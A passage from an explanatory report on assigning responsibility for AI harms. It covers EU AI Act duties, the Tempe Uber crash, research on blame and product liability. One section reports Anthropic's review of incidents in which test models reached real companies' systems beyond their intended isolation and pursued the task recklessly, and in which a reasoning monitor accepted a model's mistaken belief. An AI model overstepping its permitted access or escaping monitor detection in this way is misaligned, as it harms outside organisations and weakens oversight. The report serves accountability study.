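Employees can end up in the same position. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a warning by the legal scholar Fink that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that job could realistically prevent. Suppose the pharmacy has two pharmacists split the job of approving all 100,000 answers a month. Working full time, each would have about 12 seconds per answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need, including technical expertise, defined thresholds for stepping in, and the authority to halt the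 system. The two pharmacists might have all of these and still have too little time to check each answer properly.

### Who does what for the chatbot

The table applies the rule to the invented pharmacy. The last column matters as much as the second because most of the duties depend on information that someone else has.

| Duty | Who should have it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable harm rate | Pharmacy managers, after consulting patients and the health regulator | Measured error rates from the developer |
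| Keep the dose table correct | Chief pharmacist | The units and format that the check expects |
| Test the model and the check | Developer | Real dangerous drafts that pharmacists have confirmed |
| Test the whole service on this pharmacy's customers | Pharmacy | Notice of every new version |
| Judge whether the tests support the claim | Independent tester | Complete records from both companies |
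| Train the pharmacists | Pharmacy | The model's known weaknesses |
| Watch the referral queue and complaints | Pharmacist on duty | A live count of waiting customers |
| Watch for changes in the model's errors | Developer | Reports from every pharmacy that uses the model |
| Switch the chatbot off | Pharmacist on duty; also the developer, if a fault affects every pharmacy | Enough staff to answer the phones afterwards |
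| Enter the patient's true details | Customer | A form that explains why the age matters |

The pharmacist on duty should be able to switch the chatbot off without asking a manager. Mylius identified the lack of this authority as a possible cause of harm in an AI company. Switching off is the only duty in the table with two owners. Sharing works here because either owner can act alone, whereas shared duties are usually a bad idea because each party may wait for the other. Switching the chatbot off unnecessarily also usually does less damage than failing to switch it off when needed.

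### Duties that fall between two parties

Some failures occur even when each party does its job. Suppose the regulator lowers the limit for a children's syrup to 120 milligrams, which is 5 millilitres. The chief pharmacist enters "120" in the dose table, but the developer's check reads that column in millilitres and would now release a draft of 100 millilitres, twenty times the limit. The pharmacy was responsible for the number and the developer for the check, but nobody was responsible for the unit. The pharmacy knows when the table changes, so it should be responsible for the whole update, including testing that the check holds a draft with a dose just above the new limit.

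Reports of harm also get lost between companies. Suppose the developer supplies 20 pharmacies like this one, customers report a quarter of all dangerous answers, and an update raises dangerous answers at each pharmacy from one a month to five. Each pharmacy will receive only about one report a month, so its alarm will rarely go off. Together the 20 pharmacies will receive about 25 a month instead of five, far too many to be chance. The developer could spot the fault within a month, but only if every pharmacy passes on its reports.

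A contract can settle both problems if somebody anticipates them. The easiest way to find the gaps is to go through the control diagram from the hazard analysis and ask, for each arrow between the two companies, who checks that the message arrived and that the other side understood it.

### Provider and deployer in EU law

The EU's AI Act gives most of the duties for high-risk systems to the provider (the developer). According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, manage the data they put into it, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because the invented pharmacy's alarm could take more than two years to go off, and by then a pharmacy that deleted its logs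 after six months would have lost most of the evidence.

The Act originally required providers and deployers of every kind of AI system to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires them only to "take measures to support" that knowledge and states that they needn't guarantee any particular level. The pharmacy should aim higher, since its pharmacists have to recognise the model's typical mistakes.

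The same amendment gives a good example of dividing a duty by who can act. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only if it uses a system in order to make such images. If the provider of an image generator left out a filter, a shop that uses the generator for its catalogue isn't at fault, since it could neither detect the omission nor fix it.

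### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

A deployer can become the provider in the eyes of the law. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which this can happen:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

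The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a pharmacy buys a general assistant to answer questions about opening hours and deliveries, then adds a dose table and lets it advise on medicines. If that makes the assistant a high-risk medical device, the pharmacy becomes its provider and has all of a developer's obligations, including preparing the technical documentation and completing the assessment before release. Few pharmacies could do this without help from the company that built the assistant.

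The original provider loses its status as provider but has to cooperate with the new one. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that it must hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A company that refuses can now be fined. These duties fit the rule about knowledge well, because the original developer often knows about faults that the new provider would take months to find.

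However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers have a fair reason to want such a clause, since they can't support every use a customer might invent. But the clause is easy to add to the terms of sale, and many developers will probably include it routinely. A pharmacy that ignores it will have all of a provider's duties but no right under this article to learn what the developer knows.

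### What model makers owe those who build on them

Many developers build on a general-purpose model from another company. Under the Act, the model's maker has to give them documentation and keep it up to date. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule, which also requires the maker to record how it tested the model and the results. But the maker has to give these records only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, when they ask. The documentation for developers must cover such things as the model's intended tasks, its licence and the format of its inputs, but it doesn't have to include test results. A developer that wants to know how often a model gets doses wrong will have to negotiate for the figures or measure them itself.

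The maker of a high-risk system is in a stronger position because it must agree in writing with each supplier of a model, tool or component that goes into the system what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model take on the duties of its provider only in exceptional cases. The developer of the pharmacy's chatbot could therefore be the provider of the chatbot while another company remains the provider of the model inside it.

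Supervision is similarly divided. The AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company or group of companies built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Exceptions include regulated products such as medical devices. National authorities supervise deployers outside the group, so a complaint about one chatbot may involve two regulators.

### The dates now in force

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The dates for general-purpose models come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and most of the other dates come from the European Union's amendment.

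| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Staff knowledge of AI; the first eight banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model makers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring |
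| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

If the pharmacy's chatbot counts as a high-risk medical device, the high-risk rules start to apply in August 2028, but a system already on the market by then is exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. Replacing the model would presumably count as such a change, but it is less clear whether fine-tuning would. A developer could therefore have a reason to delay an improvement that would bring its product under the rules.

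### Four responsibilities inside one company

Duties can also go unassigned within a company, as Carlucci and colleagues found when they looked for named owners in AI companies' published arrangements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is meant to prevent this. Its safety chapter applies to the makers of the most capable models, which its drafters expected to be only 5 to 15 companies. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out four responsibilities and who would normally hold them.

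| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, and carrying out risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
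| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Ownership goes to the head of research or products because that person hears about problems early and can stop the work. But that person also wants the product to ship, so the code gives monitoring to an executive with no stake in the launch, and assurance to somebody who reports to the board. It also commits companies to give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer without access to test results would be another person blamed for harm they had little power to prevent.

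A small company can combine some of these roles. In the pharmacy example, one director could oversee the chatbot, and the manager who runs it could own the risk. The chief pharmacist could monitor the chatbot, provided her bonus doesn't depend on how many questions it answers, and an outside pharmacist could review the arrangements once a year.

The code is detailed but has limited legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that a company may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but that following it creates no presumption of compliance. Only an official harmonised standard can create that presumption, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. Companies also seem unsure what the four responsibilities require. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*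 (October 2026) concentrates on these responsibilities because they most need clarification, and includes a detailed checklist.

### The American accord and its auditors

In the United States, by contrast, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord isn't limited to future technology.

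Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

The accord is firmer about outside auditors than the EU code, which asks for external assurance only "as appropriate" and sets no date. The code is more specific about independence. It counts a person or firm as independent only if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. An auditor that earns most of its income from one AI company would probably fail that test. The code also has a binding law behind it, which the Commission can enforce even against companies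 that never signed the code.

### A misunderstanding between a developer and its tester

Testing can itself cause harm, and when it does, the tester's duties matter as much as the deployer's. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it could attack computer systems. Outside partners build some of these tests, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The model runs without the released version's safeguards so that the tests can measure everything it can do. Running it this way is safe only if the test is cut off from real systems.

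On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Mowshowitz cited, describes this review of the 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access. The three incidents in which models entered real organisations' systems involved only six of these runs, so someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

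Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company that built the exercises. In the most serious incident, a model reached several hundred rows of data belonging to a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the first two organisations it reached had noticed anything. The earliest incident had happened in April, about three months before Anthropic identified it.

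The review had also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR to examine. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the search left out a set of runs that turned out to have internet access as well. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this process found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

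Finding the known incidents is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the search can recognise cases of that kind, but the reviewer was a model from the same family as the models under review. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this, so the check shared the model's mistake, as in the pharmacy example.

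Neither company knew about the open connection, so on a strict reading of the rule neither had a duty to close it, but both could have found out with little effort. Anthropic lists precautions that it or its partner could have taken to prevent the incidents or make them less likely, such as testing every route to the internet before starting and watching the records as the tests ran. Irregular could also have checked whether a real company had the same name as its fictional one. The affected organisations could do nothing, because they didn't know a test was taking place.

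Under a reasonable division, the partner would confirm in writing that the exercise is isolated, and the developer would check this independently before switching off a model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It has since added monitoring, strengthened its test environments and set requirements that partners must meet before running an unreleased model without those safeguards.

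Anthropic has also changed its view of what caused the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had described their surroundings as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. The new view affects how duties are divided, since a testing partner can repair a connection but only the developer can retrain a model.

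METR is carrying out an independent investigation. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to the records and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, though Anthropic intends to give METR as long as it needs. Anthropic plans its own assessment of a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

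### The Commission's response and the research exemption

The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

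Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Anthropic says all four incidents occurred in the kind of tests it runs before release. If the exemption applies, the Act's rules are weakest at the stage when models run without their usual safeguards.

The first of two main replies is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the systems that the models entered were real. But the organisers meant the exercises to be simulations, and it is doubtful that a mistake turns a simulation into a real-world test. The second reply is that the makers of the most capable models have to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. The EU code explicitly includes development before release, and it lists cyberattacks among the incidents that companies should report. This is probably the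 stronger argument, although the code is voluntary and can't override an exemption in the Act.

A broad reading of the Act might also lead some developers to test less, if every test carried the risk of a fine, and these tests are how they find out what a model can do before the public gets it. The Commission could avoid this by confining its case to the missing precautions, such as the unchecked connection, and not faulting the decision to test dangerous abilities. There may also be a dispute over timing, because all four of Anthropic's incidents took place before the Commission gained the power to enforce model makers' duties.

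## Finding who was at fault

After an accident, asking who was at fault can mean asking what caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, or who must pay, and the answers can differ. Suppose the invented pharmacy's chief pharmacist types "120" into a column that the check reads in millilitres, and a child gets an overdose. Her entry helped to cause the harm, but she had no reason to suspect a problem with the unit and probably deserves little blame. An insurer that did nothing to cause the injury may pay for it. Duties assigned in advance show who was supposed to prevent the harm, but investigators first have to find out what happened.

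### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. The table uses the car's data as given in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

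| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer round it |
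| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer round; the software held back the brakes for a second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The sensors had detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. It normally used an object's earlier positions to help predict its path. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would stay in that lane. Even if it had classified her as a pedestrian, it would not have assumed she would cross, because she was not at a crosswalk.

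### Choices that left one safeguard

Uber's engineers had deliberately restricted the car's automatic braking because they worried that false alarms would make it brake violently. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software waited one second to recheck the danger or let the operator take over, but it did not warn her that it was waiting. If avoiding the crash still required braking beyond the software's limit, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even when braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

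Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results in track tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

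Vasquez was the remaining safeguard. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip, although Uber forbade operators to use phones. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Whether she was looking at the show or at work messages, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

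### Why people supervise machines badly

Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cites studies of air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring which found that people are very bad at watching automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. This is usually called automation complacency.

A more reliable machine can therefore make its human supervisor worse at catching its failures. As a hypothetical example, suppose a machine's dangerous failures fall from 100 a year to ten, but its supervisor, who used to miss one in ten, now misses half. Accidents fall only from ten a year to five, although dangerous failures have fallen by 90%. A developer that assumes the supervisor's performance stays constant will overestimate the benefit of each improvement.

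Uber made the supervisor's job harder. It originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had simplified the recording and using one person let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people. A second person might have noticed Herzberg or discouraged the supervisor from watching television.

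Uber also had cameras filming its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so it knew about the problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its safety manager was the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

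Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the managers had become complacent too. They had removed the second person partly because the tests were going so well.

### Several causes, one conviction

A common test of causation is to ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular act or fault. Several factors in the Tempe crash seem to meet this test. An attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking system would probably have prevented the crash. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software, which keeps an object's earlier positions, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Herzberg would have lived if she had used the crosswalk 380 feet away.

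The test therefore can't divide the crash into shares that add up to 100%. Singling out one cause requires a further reason, such as who broke a rule or who could most easily have prevented the crash. The NTSB called Vasquez's inattention the probable cause and listed the rest as contributing factors. The criminal case treated these causes very differently.

| The NTSB's finding | Criminal outcome |
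|---|---|
| Probable cause: the operator failed to watch the road and the system | Guilty plea to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
| Contributing: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency | No charge |
| Contributing: Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk | None |
| Contributing: Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing | None |

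The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame. It determines a "probable cause" to help prevent future accidents, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, decided not to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB's report. She had taken the case because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She sent the rest of the case back and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019).

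Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* describes the sentencing, where her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame, and that once it had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Both could be right, since Vasquez can be at fault for looking away and Uber for relying on her so heavily.

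### Does the nearest human absorb the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect a machine by taking the blame when it fails, even though the operator barely controlled it. The public then goes on trusting the technology, and the designers and managers escape attention.

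One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to understand confusing alarms. They could have recovered, but they had spent most of their careers monitoring automation, and the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

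Elish discussed Tempe before prosecutors had charged anyone. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and had not ruled out charges against the driver. The outcome fits Elish's argument in one important way, because the driver, who was the person nearest the machine, was the only one convicted.

The Tempe crash fits the theory less well in another respect, because the theory concerns people with limited control and Vasquez could have braked in time. Uber had set the conditions that made her attention likely to lapse, and she had less control over those. The NTSB describes her long glances away from the road both as deliberate and as a typical effect of automation complacency. The case is therefore better evidence that blame did not extend beyond the operator than that the operator was wrongly blamed.

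The case does not show why blame stopped there, either. Polk may have thought the criminal law did not cover Uber's conduct, or that the evidence was too weak, and neither reason would show a bias against operators. Elish also limits the claim to public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer.

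### Experiments on sharing blame

Experiments can separate the effect on blame of a driver being human from the details of a particular crash. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) had people read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Some cars had a single driver, and others had a main driver and a backup who could override the main one. Any driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The main analyses covered 786 people in the first study, 382 in the second and 586 in the third.

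In some stories only the backup made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would not have hit. People blamed human and machine backups about equally for this. In the first study, the machine backup scored about 82 and the human backup about 86, while drivers who had done nothing wrong scored about 20.

The results changed when both drivers erred, as in Tempe. The main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. These are the ratings from the second study:

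| Main driver | Backup | Rating for the human | Rating for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 70 | 60 |
| Human | Machine | 73 | 49 |
| Machine | None | Not comparable | 76 |

A machine that hit a pedestrian scored 76 when it drove alone but 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it. The first study suggests that having a second driver to share the blame does not fully explain this drop. A machine at the wheel scored 68 with another machine as backup and 57 with a human, although the drivers did exactly the same things in both stories. People also rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine as less able.

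The difference between humans and machines disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The machine's rating combined separate ratings for the car and its manufacturer, so the table can't show how much people blamed the company alone.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries might be too lenient towards makers of partly automated cars, and that national safety rules might work better. This goes beyond their evidence, because jurors hear days of testimony and argue with one another, whereas the participants in these experiments read a short story. The experiments also can't explain the outcome of the Tempe case, since no jury decided it. They do support the weaker claim that adding a human supervisor can reduce how much people blame the machine, even if the supervisor does nothing useful.

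The participants also answered questions about blame and causation in much the same way. Investigators who want to distinguish the two should expect the public to treat them as the same.

### The problem of many hands

Blame can also be hard to assign when many people contributed to a harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in a 1996 paper on accountability for computers, which Elish summarises. So many people had worked on the Therac-25, from programmers to executives, that it was hard to tell who was responsible.

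No one involved in the Tempe crash made an obviously reckless decision. The engineers who suppressed the brakes were counting on an alert operator, and the NTSB accepted that a short delay in braking might be technically reasonable. The managers who removed the second person from the car could cite the simpler tablet as a reason. Disabling Volvo's automatic braking avoided a real conflict between two systems. Each decision was easier to defend on the assumption that the other safeguards would work, but together they left the car dependent on one person's attention.

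If a company records who approved the removal of each safeguard, and which other safeguards the approver was relying on, investigators can trace responsibility afterwards. The approver might also notice that somebody had already removed one of those other safeguards.

### The responsibility gap

Records would not help if nobody could have known about the danger. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create such cases. The argument runs roughly as follows:

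1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and had enough control over it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which its makers did not write and may be unable to predict.
3. Its makers and operators can therefore lack the foresight and control that blame requires.
4. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
5. Some of the harm that learning machines do is therefore harm for which nobody deserves blame.

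Tempe is a poor example of this gap because, although the car's software may have learned to classify objects from examples, people had decided to discard Herzberg's earlier positions, suppress the brakes and leave one operator in the car. A closer example would be a pharmacy chatbot that, after retraining, confuses two medicines only when customers write in a particular dialect. No engineer programmed that error, and careful testers might easily have missed it.

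One reply is that somebody chose to release a system whose behaviour they could not predict, and could foresee that it might cause harm. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can foresee that it may bite a child without knowing which one. Uber likewise trained its operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks, and the operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. Landsberg thought the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place".

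This reply closes much of the gap, but someone who foresees a harm is not always to blame for it. The invented pharmacy expects one dangerous answer a month. If patients and the regulator agreed to that limit, the tests were sound and the chatbot prevents more harm than it causes, the pharmacy may have been right to release it. Blame then depends on whether the limit and the precautions were reasonable. As with medicines and surgery, reasonable decisions will still lead to some harm, including kinds that nobody had reason to expect.

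A second reply is that the argument rests on an unstated and mistaken assumption that only individuals can deserve blame. A company can gather information, weigh it and change its decisions, so it may have foresight and control that no single employee has. At Uber, the people who trained operators knew about jaywalkers, and the software engineers knew what their program assumed about pedestrians. Even if nobody had connected these facts, the company could have. It showed that it could act on such information when, within nine months of the crash, it set up a safety department, put a second person back in each car and changed the software.

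Blaming the company also deals with much of the problem of many hands. But it is unclear how to punish an organisation without mainly hurting staff who had no say, and managers may hide behind a corporate apology. Collective blame works less well when several organisations are involved. Uber, Volvo and the state of Arizona each influenced the test, but they had no shared procedure for making decisions, so it is hard to treat them as one group. If no one in a company could have discovered a fault, the company could not have discovered it either.

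One can also accept Matthias's premises, and that nobody deserves blame, but still hold someone responsible, because blame is only one form of responsibility. A developer that was not careless can still owe the victims an explanation, a repair and help, because it chose to run the system and is best placed to find out what went wrong. This applies even to the dialect error, since the developer can trace the fault, correct it and warn other pharmacies.

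A bereaved family may still want somebody to admit wrongdoing, which an honest developer can't do if it did nothing wrong. Careless companies may also offer explanations and repairs to avoid being blamed. Investigators should therefore look for carelessness before they accept that nobody was at fault, particularly when the company says it could not have known but itself decided what to test and which recordings to watch.

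## Deciding who pays for the harm

A court can order a company to pay for an injury even if nobody in the company is morally to blame. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends an adult dose of painkiller for a father's four-year-old daughter because he left the age box empty, and she suffers liver damage. Her family can sue for negligence or over a defective product, and the two claims require different proof.

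### What the family has to prove

To prove negligence, the family must show that the developer or the pharmacy owed the child a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the injury. This claim is fairly strong, because the developer could have made the check treat an empty box as "unknown" at almost no cost. It would be much weaker if the model had confused two medicines in a way that careful testers could easily have missed.

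A product claim concerns the chatbot's safety rather than the company's conduct. The family must prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Lawyers call this strict liability because it requires no proof of carelessness, but the test for a defect can still involve judging whether the design was careless. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in an appeal, describes two tests that Florida courts use. Under one, courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, they ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to asking what a careful designer would have done.

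A still stricter rule imposes liability even without a defect. Courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and some legal scholars would extend it to certain uses of AI.

| Basis of the claim | What the family must prove | What the developer's test records can do |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty of care, carelessness, cause, injury | Good tests suggest care; a known fault left unrepaired suggests carelessness |
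| Defective product | Defect, cause, injury | Failure rates help show how safe the chatbot was; careful testing is no defence in itself |
| Strict liability without a defect | Cause, injury | They matter mainly as evidence of what the chatbot does |

The same record can help either side. The developer would point to 300,000 test questions that produced no dangerous answer. The family would search them for questions with an empty age box and, if they found none, argue that the developer never tested an obvious mistake.

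VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect such records to hurt AI companies, whose leaders have publicly warned about the dangers of their own products. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation", they write, and they predict that company lawyers will push for less of it. They also expect companies to argue that speaking often about dangers and working to reduce them shows that they were taking care. Silence gives a company limited protection in a negligence case, because it can be liable for a danger it should have known about. But a company would find it very hard to explain to a jury why it listed the empty age box in a hazard analysis and then released the system without fixing it.

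### Recovering the full amount from one company

Suppose a court sets the child's damages at £300,000 and finds the developer 60% responsible and the pharmacy 40%. If each company owes only its own share, the family collects £120,000 from the pharmacy and has to get the other £180,000 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the family loses that money.

Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full £300,000 from either company. If the pharmacy pays the whole sum, it can then claim £180,000 from the developer. The pharmacy therefore bears the risk that the developer can't pay. Unlike the family, the pharmacy chose the developer and could have checked the developer's insurance before signing the contract.

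### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) allows joint and several liability whenever two or more companies are liable for the same damage from a defective product. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December. A chatbot released in November 2026 stays under the old rules, presumably until someone substantially modifies it.

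The new definition of a product includes software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites recital 13, in the directive's explanatory preamble, which treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that puts its own name on a product also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to firms that sell AI agents under their own brand. If the invented pharmacy's chatbot carries the pharmacy's logo, the pharmacy could therefore be liable without fault even though it wrote none of the software. The maker of the language model can be liable too, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside a business.

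Chatbots are harder to classify than most software because Recital 13 also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a printed newspaper was not defective merely because its health column gave harmful advice. A developer might argue that a wrong dose is only information. The family could reply that the father relied on software that was supposed to work out and check a dose, and that it failed. The family's argument seems stronger, but courts can't settle the question until they hear claims under the new rules.

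It is also unclear how judges will apply the test for a defect, which is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer could argue that the chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 100,000, a lower rate than the old phone line's. The family could argue that people are entitled to expect a pharmacy's chatbot never to give a small child an adult dose because a box was left empty. The directive requires courts to consider foreseeable use and the needs of the product's intended users, which favours the family. It also provides that a product isn't defective merely because a better version came out later.

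### Evidence and presumptions

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove. Once the family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

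- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
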